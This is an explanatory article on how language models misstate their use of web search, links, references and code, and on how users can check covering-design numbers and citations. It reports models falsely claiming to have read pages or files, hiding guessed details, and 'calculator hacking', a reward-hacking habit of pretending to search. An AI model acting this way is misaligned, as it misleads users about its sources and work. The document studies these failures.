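The clearest false claims come from assistants that could not open web pages. The service behind the WildChat conversations had no web access, but O'Brien and colleagues found 221 programming conversations in which users seemed to expect it, usually because they had supplied a link. In one, a user linked to a page of software documentation, and the model replied with "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. In another, the model wrote that it had reviewed a file on the code-sharing site GitHub and drew a conclusion about the program's audio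 format.

A web address often contains words from the page's title, which may be enough for a model to write a plausible summary, but the summary can easily be wrong. One user linked to an article about combining forecasting models, and objected when the model summarised it as an article on another topic.

Sometimes the invented details are correct. A user asked for a program to analyse the passenger list of the Titanic, a data set used in many programming lessons, and the model used the right column names without opening the file. When another user linked to a less familiar set of weather data, the model wrote a program that relied on columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", which did not exist. The program failed, and the model told the user to check that the data had loaded correctly and contained those columns, without mentioning that it had guessed the names.

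The same could happen with covering numbers. A model may correctly recall a famous value, then attribute it to a literature review it never did. The correct value would make the claimed review more believable. For a less familiar value, the model could make the same claim about a wrong number.

O'Brien and colleagues found explicit corrections, such as "I cannot access links", in 25.3% of the 221 conversations. They did not count how often the model falsely claimed to have read a page, and the remaining conversations did not all contain such a claim. In many, the model wrote a program based on guesses about a web page, sometimes with a warning that the user might have to adapt it.

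Some users also repeated this kind of request. Of the 144 internet addresses (a rough proxy for users) that produced one, 26 did so in more than one conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of the conversations. None of the 62 addresses that asked for a picture or other non-text output did so again. Users can easily see that a picture is missing, but they can't easily tell from a summary whether the model read the page. But users who got a plain refusal may also have left the service, so the pattern doesn't prove that the others still believed the model could read links.

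Asking the model what it can do may not help either. One user asked a model to compare two linked files. The model asked for them as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it could not receive files. Knowing the model's name doesn't settle whether it can search the web, because the same model can have search on one website and not on another, depending on how the operator sets up the service.

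### When a search tool does something else

A record of tool use is better evidence than the model's claim, but a model can call a search tool without searching for anything. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe what they call *calculator hacking*, a habit in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search.

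On the nine-person problem, a model with this habit could enter 36 ÷ 10 in its browser, round the result up to four, and present four as something it had found online. A notice that the model had used the web would be accurate but misleading, so the user would need to see what the model had entered.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, class the habit as *reward hacking*, earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, similarly write that GPT-5.1 learned to invoke search superficially. Training could produce this habit if it rewarded using the browser and the scoring didn't distinguish searching from doing arithmetic.

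In a sample of ChatGPT conversations with the later GPT-5.4, a grading model found this behavior in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. The share must be higher among replies that claim a search, because most replies involve no search. The sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

To predict how a new model will behave, OpenAI's researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the real service. Even a laboratory test that uses real questions can therefore badly underestimate how often a model falsely claims to have searched.

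The method worked better for GPT-5.1. When Sheahan and Carroll had that model continue old WildChat conversations, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use. Nobody had written those conversations to provoke calculator hacking, so the behavior can occur without a trick question.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested how much grading suffers when the grader can't see the model's chain of thought, as most users can't. They used WildChat to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in various ways. The predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grading model could read the chain of thought, and 4.0 when it saw only the tool calls and replies. Tool calls and replies therefore seem to contain much of the evidence, although both errors are large. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, about threefold. A user with a full record of searches may still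 be unable to tell that the model doubted its answer.

### Searching without opening the results

A search tool typically returns a title, a URL and a few lines of text for each result. Sometimes that is enough for a model to get the right number. Krug's paper on the 12-point covering, for example, is titled *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41*.

Other titles are misleading on their own. Stanton and Buskens's *An Upper Approximation to the BIBD (15, 21, 7, 5, 2)* presents a substitute for a design that does not exist, but a model that saw only the title could easily conclude that the design exists. It might then cite the paper as evidence for the design, with the correct title, authors and year.

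Turning on search also doesn't guarantee that a model uses the results. Search brought no consistent benefit in the reference test by Xu and colleagues. The 13 models averaged 52.7% invalid references without search and 54.8% with search and step-by-step reasoning, and for nine of them the rate changed by less than one percentage point.

These small changes are surprising, because a model that reads search results before writing should produce a noticeably different list. Either most of these models made little use of the results, or the outside service that ran the models did not start a real search. In both cases, a user can request a search and get a list that is no better.

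### Do the sources of research agents exist, and do they support the text?

*Deep research agents* are systems that run many searches, open pages and write a long report with links. Rao and colleagues compared two such agents with eight models that had simpler search features, on the same 100 research questions. Of the agents' links, 10.7% were dead with no copy in the Internet Archive, and so probably invented, compared with 4.8% for the other models.

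But the difference comes entirely from one agent. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and 13.3% of its links were invented. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, less than the average for the simpler systems. The table shows how these rates add up over a whole report.

| System | Links per question | Invented | Invented links per question |
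|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | about 15 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | about 1.4 |

Google's agent evidently did worse than the same model with ordinary search, which had a rate of 4.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many pages may combine their addresses into new ones that look right, while OpenAI's agent may restrict itself to pages it visited. They could not check either idea without access to the systems.

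OpenAI's agent also gave dead links, about 10% of its total, but the Archive had copies of roughly two thirds of those pages, so those links had once worked. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent retrieved them from a partly outdated index. This is reasonable evidence, though a model could also reproduce an old address from its training data.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the Archive saved it would count as invented. The systems are also old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

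A model can list many links without having read the sources carefully. On a separate set of questions from 32 fields, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's.

An invented link shows that the model did not read the source, since the page never existed, but a working link doesn't show that the model read the page or that the page supports the text. Rao and colleagues mention quotations that do not appear on the cited page, but they leave measuring how common these are to later work. When they gave models a tool for testing links, the models removed nearly all the dead ones. The tool doesn't compare the text with the page, so a report whose links all work could still misrepresent its sources.

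The developers of the proof-writing system QED found this problem in mathematics, where models cited real papers for theorems that the papers do not contain. With covering designs, the mismatch can be harder to notice because the number may be correct. Suppose an agent opens the 1995 tables by Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, sees 41 for C(12,6,4), and cites them as proof that 41 is the minimum. The source is real and the minimum is 41, but the table proves only that 41 blocks are enough, and nobody had ruled out 40 until 2026.

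### Why "the best known value" is easy to get wrong

A single missed paper can make a claim about the best known value false, while a summary of a broad topic can leave one out and still be mostly right. "The best known covering has N blocks" means that someone has published a covering with N blocks and that nobody has published a smaller one. One published example proves the first part, but the second depends on every paper, preprint and table on the subject, including those the model didn't find. So does the claim "No such design is known."

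Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding any particular paper, which would be very good. If the record for a covering appears in only one paper, the search will miss it one time in ten. If a user asks for 20 records from 20 different papers, and the chances are independent, the search will find all of them only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

Even a careful search can lead to a false claim. In October 2026, the Covering Repository did not yet include Gippini Requeijo's proof that C(18,11,3) is 10. A model that checked the repository could accurately report that the value is 9 or 10, but it would be wrong if it added that nobody knows which.

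A relevant result may also appear under another name. In the nine-person problem, we can list the four people left out of each group instead of the five in it. The groups cover every pair exactly when every set of seven people includes at least one of these sets of four. This is because choosing seven people leaves out two, and a group contains those two exactly when the four people outside the group are all among the seven.

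Mathematicians study this second version as a *Turán problem*, named after Pál Turán. A paper on Turán problems can determine a covering number without using the word "covering", so a search for "covering designs" may miss it.

A model can avoid most of this risk by claiming less than "nobody knows the value", which no search can establish. It could give the bounds in the Covering Repository with the date it accessed them, and report that a search for later papers under certain terms found none. All of that can be true even if the search missed a paper.

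### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, a successful literature search by GPT-5 led to a false announcement. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician known for posing hard ones. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* describes the site as a database of 1,103 problems, with references to published solutions.

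According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first credited GPT-5 with identifying ten problems "listed as open" and making partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

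The two posts sound alike but make different claims. "Listed as open" describes an entry on Bloom's website, while "previously unsolved" describes the state of mathematics. "Found solutions" can mean either working out a proof or locating one that someone else published. Alongside "previously unsolved", it suggested that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs.

Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about them. Weil deleted his post.

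By Bloom's account, GPT-5 found references, which credit the people who solved the problems. People describing the search were the ones who claimed the problems had been unsolved. Some critics then overcorrected. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own.

The search was useful because GPT-5 located solutions that the person maintaining a specialist database had missed, and anyone could check them by reading the papers. But the ten solutions it found don't show how many other published ones it missed, so if GPT-5 finds nothing, that is not enough reason to call a problem unsolved.

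The same caution applies to Bloom's list and to any table of covering numbers. An entry marked "open" means the people who maintain the list don't know of a solution. Before these references came to light, a model could have opened Bloom's website, reported accurately that it listed the ten problems as open, and concluded that nobody had solved them, when all ten had been solved.

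## What changes when the model writes and runs a program?

If no paper or table gives the answer, a model may still be able to compute it by writing a program, as long as it runs the program and doesn't invent the output. On the hard design problems of Pati and colleagues, all twelve models produced more valid solutions when they could run Python. Programs written by models have also constructed previously unknown designs. But a program can search for the wrong thing or stop too early, and most programs that can find a design can't prove that no better one exists.

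### The same problems with Python

Pati and colleagues gave the models the same 329 problems again, now with a *sandbox*, a sealed environment for running programs without internet access. It contained Python and three packages for solving satisfiability and similar problems. A model had up to eight rounds to run programs, read their output and submit a final answer. Each program could run for 15 seconds, or up to 60 if the model asked. The sandbox did not include the benchmark's own code, so the models had to write their own search programs from the English description.

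The last two columns of the table cover only the 228 problems that have a solution, where a model must construct one to get credit.

| Model | All problems, no tools | All problems, with tools | Solvable problems, no tools | Solvable problems, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 62% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 45% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 46% | 70% |
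| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | 19% | 66% |
| Grok-4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 43% | 61% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 18% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | 36% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | 40% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | 1% | 4% |

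The average gain of 28 percentage points that Pati and colleagues report covers only the six models they class as leading. Over all twelve models, the gain is about 20 points. Tools raised the leading models' average accuracy from 43.8% to 71.8%, an increase of about 64%, though Pati and colleagues write that tools roughly double it.

Claude Opus 4.7 improved mainly because it finished more often. Its attempts without a usable answer fell from 130 to five, while its invalid solutions fell only from 47 to 44. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved mainly because it made fewer mistakes, and its invalid solutions fell from 175 to 70.

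With tools, Opus built six of the nine block designs and Sonnet built four, though neither had produced a valid one without tools. GPT-5.5 went from five to six. Gemini-3.1-Pro built 15 of the 16 golfers' schedules, up from four.

Running a program can also be cheaper than a long chain of thought. With tools, GPT-5.5 wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem instead of 9,100, and its average cost fell from 28 to 15 cents. But Sonnet's cost rose from 7 to 17 cents; it had written much less without tools.

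Invalid solutions remained common, however. Sonnet's witness gap, the difference between recognising that a solution exists and producing one, shrinks from 53.5 to 21.3 points when the model can call a solver, although Pati and colleagues write that it closes. For GPT-5.5, the gap grows slightly, from 12.2 to 13.3 points, and the model submitted 44 invalid solutions with tools compared with 40 without. A short program could have tested each solution before submission, so the models either skipped this step or tested the wrong conditions.

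GPT-OSS-120B is the only model whose overall score fell with tools, because it earned less credit from its habit of answering "impossible". It got 24 fewer of the impossible problems right, but produced 48 valid solutions, up from 34 without tools.

Llama-3.3-70B's higher score, by contrast, overstates its improvement. It got 77 more problems right, but only five of those gains came from valid solutions. The other 72 came from correctly answering "impossible", and its results imply that it gave that answer to 264 of the 329 problems. Half of its Python calls used NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, which Pati and colleagues don't list among the sandbox's packages. If their list is complete, those programs stopped with an error before searching anything. Llama may then have treated the failure as evidence that no solution exists.

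### Eight rounds or four

Pati and colleagues also report that halving the limit from eight rounds to four erases up to 37 points of accuracy. They didn't run the models again with the lower limit. They took the records of the eight-round runs and counted a correct answer only if the model had reached it within the first k rounds:

SIM@k = (correct answers reached within k rounds) / (all problems)

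Sonnet scores 33.7% within four rounds and 70.5% within eight, so stopping at four loses about 37 points. Of its 232 correct answers, 121 took five rounds or more.

The models needed so many rounds because they seldom had a working program at first. Pati and colleagues describe most successful runs as repeated attempts to formulate the problem, correct the program and run it. Sonnet solved no problems in one round and only 6.1% within two. GPT-5.5 solved 41.0% within two rounds, and limiting it to four would lower its score by 18 points. The same limit would not change Llama's score, because all its correct answers came within two rounds.

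The models also weren't told how many rounds they had. A model told it had four rounds could skip exploratory programs and submit earlier, so Pati and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Many successful runs were long, but the records don't show how well the same models would do if they had to plan for a shorter run.

### FunSearch

A solver had already settled all of these problems, but models can also write programs for open ones. An influential early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Its best-known result is a *cap set*, a set of points, like GPT-6 Astra's 12,544, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. FunSearch's set has 512 points with eight coordinates each, and the previous record was 496.

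In the system that Davis (2024) describes in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a human programmer writes most of the search program, and the language model writes only the function that gives each point its priority. The program sorts all the points by priority and goes through them in that order, adding each point to the set unless it would break the rule together with two points already there.

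The priorities make a large difference. If all points have the same priority and the program takes them in dictionary order, it adds every point made only of 0s and 1s and rejects every point that contains a 2. For example, it rejects 02 because 00 and 01 are already in the set and the three add up to 03. With eight coordinates, this gives 2⁸ = 256 points, half as many as FunSearch found.

FunSearch starts with simple priority functions and scores each by the size of the set it produces. It prompts the model with two high-scoring functions to write a third, runs the new function, adds it to the collection with its score, and repeats the process. According to Rosin, each run generated 2.5 million programs, and only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points.

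Davis considers the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. He argues that the model's contribution shows remarkably little mathematical understanding, since it is given no information about the problem or the rest of the program. He also argues that the method suits only a narrow class of problems, because it needs a program that can score every attempt. He finds it more interesting that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg examined one of the functions and noticed a symmetry that nobody had recognised. Ellenberg used the symmetry to narrow the search and got a better result on a related problem about large numbers of coordinates.

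Davis's criticism is about how much credit the model deserves. It doesn't weaken the result, since a checker can confirm that the 512 points form a cap set. But finding this set proves only that the maximum size is at least 512. Davis notes that mathematicians know the exact maximum only for up to six coordinates.

### A thousand programs and one checker

CPro1, a system that Rosin built for combinatorial designs, gives the model a definition of the problem and lets it choose the whole search method. It works as follows:

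1. A person supplies a written definition of the design, a checker, some cases with known solutions for practice, and some open cases.
2. The system asks the model for 20 different search strategies and repeats the request 50 times, which gives 1,000 strategies. For each one, the model first describes the method in detail and then writes a program with adjustable settings.
3. The system tests up to 1,000 combinations of settings on the practice cases for half a second each, then the best 100 for five seconds and the best ten for 50 seconds.
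4. The system selects the five best programs and asks the model for faster versions of them.
5. These five programs run on the practice cases for two hours each, and the best two then run on the open cases for 48 hours.
6. The checker tests every design that the programs produce. If a design for an open case passes, it proves that such a design exists.

A full run takes about a week on one computer. Most of the 1,000 programs fail, often for trivial reasons. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 50 programs that used simulated annealing, and 37 of them stopped immediately because they miscounted their inputs by one. Such mistakes waste only computing time, because a broken program produces nothing that passes the checker. In a chat without a checker, the wrong answer reaches the user.

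*Simulated annealing* was one of the methods the models proposed most often. It starts with a random arrangement and measures how far it is from meeting the conditions. It then makes small random changes. It keeps every change that reduces this error and sometimes keeps one that increases it, because a search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck. In one successful program, the probability of keeping a change that raises the error by Δ was

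e^(−Δ/0.444)

or about 10.5% for an increase of one and 1.1% for an increase of two.

Many of the models' programs quickly reduced this probability almost to zero and got stuck. Successful ones often kept the formula fixed throughout, sometimes because the automatic tuning had chosen that setting. Rosin notes that the models' descriptions of their strategies didn't explain why this would help, and that it seemed to be a lucky accident. The method seems to have come more from testing many versions than from the models' insight. On one open case, the program with the formula above took a median of 10 hours, compared with 21 hours for a search Rosin had written himself.

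Rosin tested CPro1 on 16 types of design from the *Handbook of Combinatorial Designs*, a standard 2006 reference. With GPT-4o, it solved open cases for six of them. Rosin had already solved cases of two of these types by hand and used them while developing the system, so the other four are better evidence that the method works on new problems.

In a second paper, Rosin used the reasoning model o3-mini and solved open cases for seven of the 16 types, including everything that GPT-4o had solved. o3-mini also solved open cases for three of four problems from papers that appeared in February 2025. In smaller runs of 40 programs each, it succeeded significantly more often than GPT-4o on all four types that Rosin compared. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that better models need fewer attempts.

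### A packing array with 21 rows

One of the solved cases is a *packing array*, a table in which any two rows may have the same number in at most one column. The goal is to have as many rows as possible. For tables with 14 columns and entries from 0 to 8, the *Handbook* gave 18 rows as the best known value, and other researchers later reached 20 with solvers. CPro1 produced a table with 21 rows.

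The *Handbook* already gave 21 as the upper limit, and a short count shows why 22 rows are impossible. Each column would have 22 entries but only nine different numbers. The fewest pairs of rows agree when the numbers are spread as evenly as possible, with four appearing three times and five appearing twice. A number that appears three times gives three pairs of agreeing rows, and a number that appears twice gives one, so each column has at least 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17 such pairs. Fourteen columns have at least 14 × 17 = 238, but 22 rows form only 231 pairs, and each pair may agree in only one column.

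With 21 rows, the same count gives at least 15 agreeing pairs in each column, and so at least 210 in the whole table. Since 21 rows form exactly 210 pairs, every two rows must agree in exactly one column. This strict requirement helps explain why such a table is hard to find. A checker can confirm one with only 2,940 comparisons, one for each pair of rows in each column.

The goal here is the largest table, so a construction gives a lower bound rather than the upper bound it gives for coverings. The program's table proves that 21 rows are possible. CPro1 settled the question only because somebody had already proved, with a counting argument, that 22 rows are impossible.

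### Designs that these searches did not find

CPro1 solved no open cases of covering designs or balanced incomplete block designs with either GPT-4o or o3-mini, although its programs solved practice cases of both. Rosin notes that many people have already searched for better coverings with simulated annealing and similar methods, and have collected the results in an online repository. He thinks CPro1 may have succeeded mainly on designs that had received less attention. He also says CPro1 applies standard methods and does not invent new ones, so a person could have done the same experiments by hand.

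The large Steiner systems that Epoch AI lists as an unsolved problem are probably out of reach for this kind of search. For example, the divisibility conditions allow a system with 25 points and blocks of seven. The program would have to choose 25,300 blocks from 480,700 possible ones so that each of the 177,100 sets of six points lies in exactly one chosen block.

A computer could check such a list almost immediately. But Epoch AI thinks even an optimised brute-force search is unlikely to find a solution, and it expects that finding one will take a new idea. Keevash's 2014 theorem doesn't guarantee that a system exists below the problem's limit of 200 points, although Epoch AI sees no reason to think there is none. As with the 15-point design, getting whole numbers in the divisibility test doesn't prove that the 25-point system exists.

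### When the program solves a different problem

A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Suppose a model writes the conditions for the nine-person problem and uses the Python expression `range(1, 9)` for the list of people. Python stops before the second number, so the list contains only people 1 to 8. The solver then finds four groups that cover every pair among these eight people. The model reports that four groups are enough for nine people, which agrees with the Schönheim formula.

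A separate checker that uses all nine people would catch this mistake, because the four groups must leave out at least one pair that includes person 9. But a program's conditions can also be too strict. If the program requires every pair to meet exactly once instead of at least once, the solver will report that no solution exists for any number of groups, because each group covers ten pairs and 36 is not a multiple of ten. The checker then has no list to test, so somebody has to examine the conditions in the program.

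Pati and colleagues had a similar problem while building their benchmark. A filter in one of their tools rejected valid networks whose points were not labelled in a standard order. Relabelling the points doesn't change whether a network meets the conditions, so the team bypassed the filter.

Mistakes in translating the problem may also explain why two models with tools did worse on the easier problems that came with part of a solution. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 83% of these problems and 100% of the other solvable ones, and GPT-5.5 solved 83% and 98%. A solver doesn't depend on recalling well-known solutions, so the models may have entered some of the given values incorrectly. A different mix of problem types could also explain part of the difference.

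### When the search ends without a design

With tools, Grok-4.20 still answered "impossible" to at least 31 solvable problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 to at least 12. The published counts don't show why, but a model could easily make this mistake when a search runs out of time. The slowest 1% of the hard problems took the benchmark's own solver about 11 minutes or more, while the models' programs had to finish within 60 seconds.

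More than half of the programs that the two Claude models ran were plain loops without a solver, which take much longer as problems grow. A loop can get through the nine-person problem in seconds, but with ten people and five groups of five, there are 8.1 billion choices. At a million choices a second, testing them all would take more than two hours, so a program that stops after a minute without finding a covering has tested less than 1% of them.

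Five groups are too few for ten people. Each person must meet nine others, four at a time, so each must be in at least three groups. That requires at least 30 places in total, or six groups of five. A model that answered "impossible" because its program had timed out would be guessing, even though the answer is right, because an unfinished search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

Searches like those in CPro1 can't prove impossibility however long they run. Rosin told the models to write programs that don't stop until they find a valid design, so if there is none, the program runs until the system stops it. This can happen in practice, because one of the balanced ternary designs that the *Handbook* lists as open turned out not to exist. Rosin reports that CPro1 found no solution to the open cases of difference triangle sets, but that a later search with specialised hardware solved some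 of them. After 48 hours without a design, the program's output would look the same whether the case had no solution or needed a better search.

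## How can a user check the number and the sources?

A user can check a design without knowing how the model found it. But a list of blocks, a claim of impossibility and a "best known" value each need different evidence, and a model may give evidence for one while claiming another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| N blocks are enough | A list of N blocks that passes a checker |
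| Fewer than N is impossible | A proof the user can follow, or a complete search that somebody else can check |
| N is the minimum | Both of the above |
| N is the best known value | A table or paper, with its date |

### A checker for the nine-person problem

Suppose a model says that four groups of five are enough for nine people, and gives 12345, 12367, 12489 and 56789. The list looks right, because each group has five people and everyone attends at least two groups, as the Schönheim argument requires. This Python program tests it:

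```python
from itertools import combinations

def check(blocks, v, k, t):
    points = range(1, v + 1)
    for b in blocks:
        if len(set(b)) != k or not set(b) <= set(points):
            return "bad block", b
    for s in combinations(points, t):
        if not any(set(s) <= set(b) for b in blocks):
            return "not covered", s
    return "number of blocks", len(blocks)

print(check([(1,2,3,4,5), (1,2,3,6,7), (1,2,4,8,9), (5,6,7,8,9)], 9, 5, 2))
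```

The first loop confirms that each block has k different points, all between 1 and v. The second loop goes through every set of t points and looks for a block that contains all of them.

For the pair 3 and 7, the first block contains 3 but not 7, and the second contains both, so the program moves on. For 3 and 8, the first two blocks contain 3 without 8, and the last two contain 8 without 3. The program stops there and prints `('not covered', (3, 8))`. The list also misses the pairs 3 and 9, 4 and 6, and 4 and 7. The correct five-block list, 12345, 16789, 26789, 34567 and 34589, passes.

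The values of v, k and t should come from the user's question, because the model's program may have changed them. The user should also run the checker themselves or look at the record of the tool call, since models sometimes invent program output. If the model wrote the checker, the user can test it on a list with a known mistake. For example, the list 12347, 12567, 34568 and 12789 misses only pairs that include person 9, so a checker that leaves out person 9 could accept it.

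A failed check rules out one list. It doesn't prove that every list of four groups fails.

### Checking a claim of impossibility

For nine people, a user can read the counting proof that four groups are too few, or run a complete search. The search program should report that it tested all 10,009,125 choices of four groups, or give the reason it could safely skip some.

Larger problems usually need a solver, but "unsatisfiable" is a single word that a model can write without running one. A trustworthy result comes with a *proof log*, a file in which the solver records the new clauses it derives. A separate program can then check each step. Take these four clauses:

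- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The log needs only two lines. The first is the new clause "a". To check it, the program sets a to false. The first original clause then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, so a must be true. The second line is a contradiction. With a true, the third original clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces b to be false, so no values work. The program checks both lines by following forced values, without searching.

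To check the proof, a reader needs the formulas, the log and the name of the program that checked the log. If the proof divides the problem into cases, the reader also needs an argument that no case is missing. Krug's proof for the 12-point covering used 81 formulas, and omitting one would have left a gap in the proof.

A valid log proves only that the formulas have no solution. The formulas may express the wrong problem, so it helps to run the same program on a case with a known answer. For nine people and a limit of five groups, the solver should find a covering that passes the checker. A program that wrongly requires every pair to meet exactly once would fail this test. Passing the test makes an error less likely but doesn't rule one out.

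### What the tables record

Looking up a published value is usually quicker than proving it again. The La Jolla Covering Repository's tables are good evidence for upper bounds because, according to its *Contribute a covering design* page, contributors had to submit a file of blocks, which went into the database only after verification.

The archived data set, *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026), contains a history of improvements and the coverings themselves, so a user can run a checker on any entry. Its records also give lower bounds. If the lower bound equals the number of blocks, the table treats the value as exact, but a list of blocks can't confirm a lower bound, so the user has to find the proof.

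The archive is dated 24 April 2026, but the database stopped accepting new coverings on 1 March, so users need the Covering Repository for later results. Software can also depend on the older database. The *Covering Designs* page in the manual for Sage, a free mathematics program, describes a function that downloads the "best known" covering from the La Jolla website.

The *Handbook of Combinatorial Designs* covers many other kinds of design, but its second edition dates from November 2006. The book's home page, *Handbook of Combinatorial Designs, Second Edition*, links to later results and corrections. Dinitz's *New Results* lists the page that each new result would change, who reported it and when. These updates can also be old. For example, *New results in Part VI*, which updates the part that includes coverings, was last edited on 18 October 2019. Somebody may since have solved a case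 that is open in the book and missing from the updates.

In the tables by Gordon and Stinson, bold numbers are known to be exact, while most of the others are only upper bounds. Copying a table as plain text removes the bold, so the 41 for C(12,6,4), which was only an upper bound at the time, looks just like the 5 for C(9,5,2), which is exact. A model that reads the plain text could easily report both as minimums.

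Published tables can also be wrong. The 1995 tables by Gordon and colleagues gave C(14,7,3) as 14. The Schönheim lower bound is also 14, so the upper and lower bounds seemed to agree. *Errata*, a page of corrections, reports that the number apparently came from a program bug and that the team couldn't construct the covering. Stanislaw Radziszowski later proved that the value is 15. The team had used this entry and another faulty one to derive further bounds, and nine entries in all had to go up by one.

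The publisher also marked two coverings as optimal by mistake. One used 47 blocks of five to cover every set of three from 14 points, but Gordon and Stinson's later table gives 43 blocks. A model could therefore cite the 1995 paper accurately and still be wrong about the smallest number of blocks.

### Checking a reference

The quickest first check is the identifier, such as a web link or a DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. If it leads nowhere, the paper may still exist, so the user should search for the title before calling the reference invented. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked models with web search for references to real papers, 75.5% of the DOIs were correct and the models left out another 16.0%. If a web link is broken, the Internet Archive may have an old copy of the page.

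If the identifier works, the user can check that the title and authors match, because some false references carry the DOI of an unrelated paper. The journal and year are worth checking too, because errors in the important details tend to occur together. When the models gave the wrong year, the DOI was also wrong 91% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that checking the author, journal or conference, and year is enough to detect a reference that describes another paper entirely. Differences in a page number or the spelling of a title matter less if the user can still find the paper.

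The last step is to open the paper and check whether it supports the claim. For a covering number, this means finding the same v, k and t and seeing whether the paper proves a minimum or only gives an upper bound. A correction may also have appeared since, as it did for C(14,7,3).

A user cannot rely on another model to do these checks. Rao and colleagues summarise tests in which GPT-5.2 tried to detect false references. Its F1 score, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, was 96% when researchers had made the references up for the test, but 33% in real cases. In another set of tests, systems for spotting wrongly used citations were nearly perfect when they could read the cited paper, but only 66–80% accurate when it was behind a paywall.

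### Correcting links automatically

Two studies from April 2026 tested whether software can correct false references. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker called urlhealth, which labels a link "live" if the page loads. If the website returns a "not found" error, urlhealth looks for a copy in the Internet Archive. It labels the link "dead" if it finds one and "likely hallucinated" if it doesn't. It labels the link "unknown" if it gets any other response, such as when a website blocks automated visitors.

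Three models answered 435 questions from various fields and could use the tool to test and replace their links. The table below shows the share of broken links. The paper gives two sets of results with the tool, one in its text and one in a table. For the results from the paper's table, the figures below are the sum of the "dead" and "likely hallucinated" links.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool, text | With the tool, table |
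|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The paper's table may include links that a model proposed and later replaced, but that would not explain why Claude's figure is lower in the table. Both the table and the text show that the tool removed most of the broken links, but only the figures in the text support the claim that fewer than 1% remained for every model.

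Between 10% and 20% of the links remained "unknown". Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 such links from an earlier test, and 11% were dead. If the same share were dead here, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links would be broken without appearing in either count.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but often kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live.

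### Correcting the details of a reference

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a tool called clibib, which retrieves a paper's details from bibliographic databases. In the more successful version of their experiment, a model wrote a reference using web search. A program then looked up the paper's record, and the model revised its reference to match.

The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors in 0.8% of the details that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to search, call the tool and write the reference in one process.

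More than a fifth of the references still contained an error after the revision. The revision fully corrected 57.9% of the references that originally had one or two wrong details, but just two of the 14 that had at least three details from the wrong paper. Some papers were also missing from the databases.

The experiment probably makes correction look easier than it is for a user. The published procedure looks up each paper using the link, DOI or title from the benchmark's data, not from the model's reference. A user who has only the model's reference may look up the wrong paper. Using the benchmark's data also makes the comparison with the one-process version less fair, because in that version the models had to find the paper themselves.

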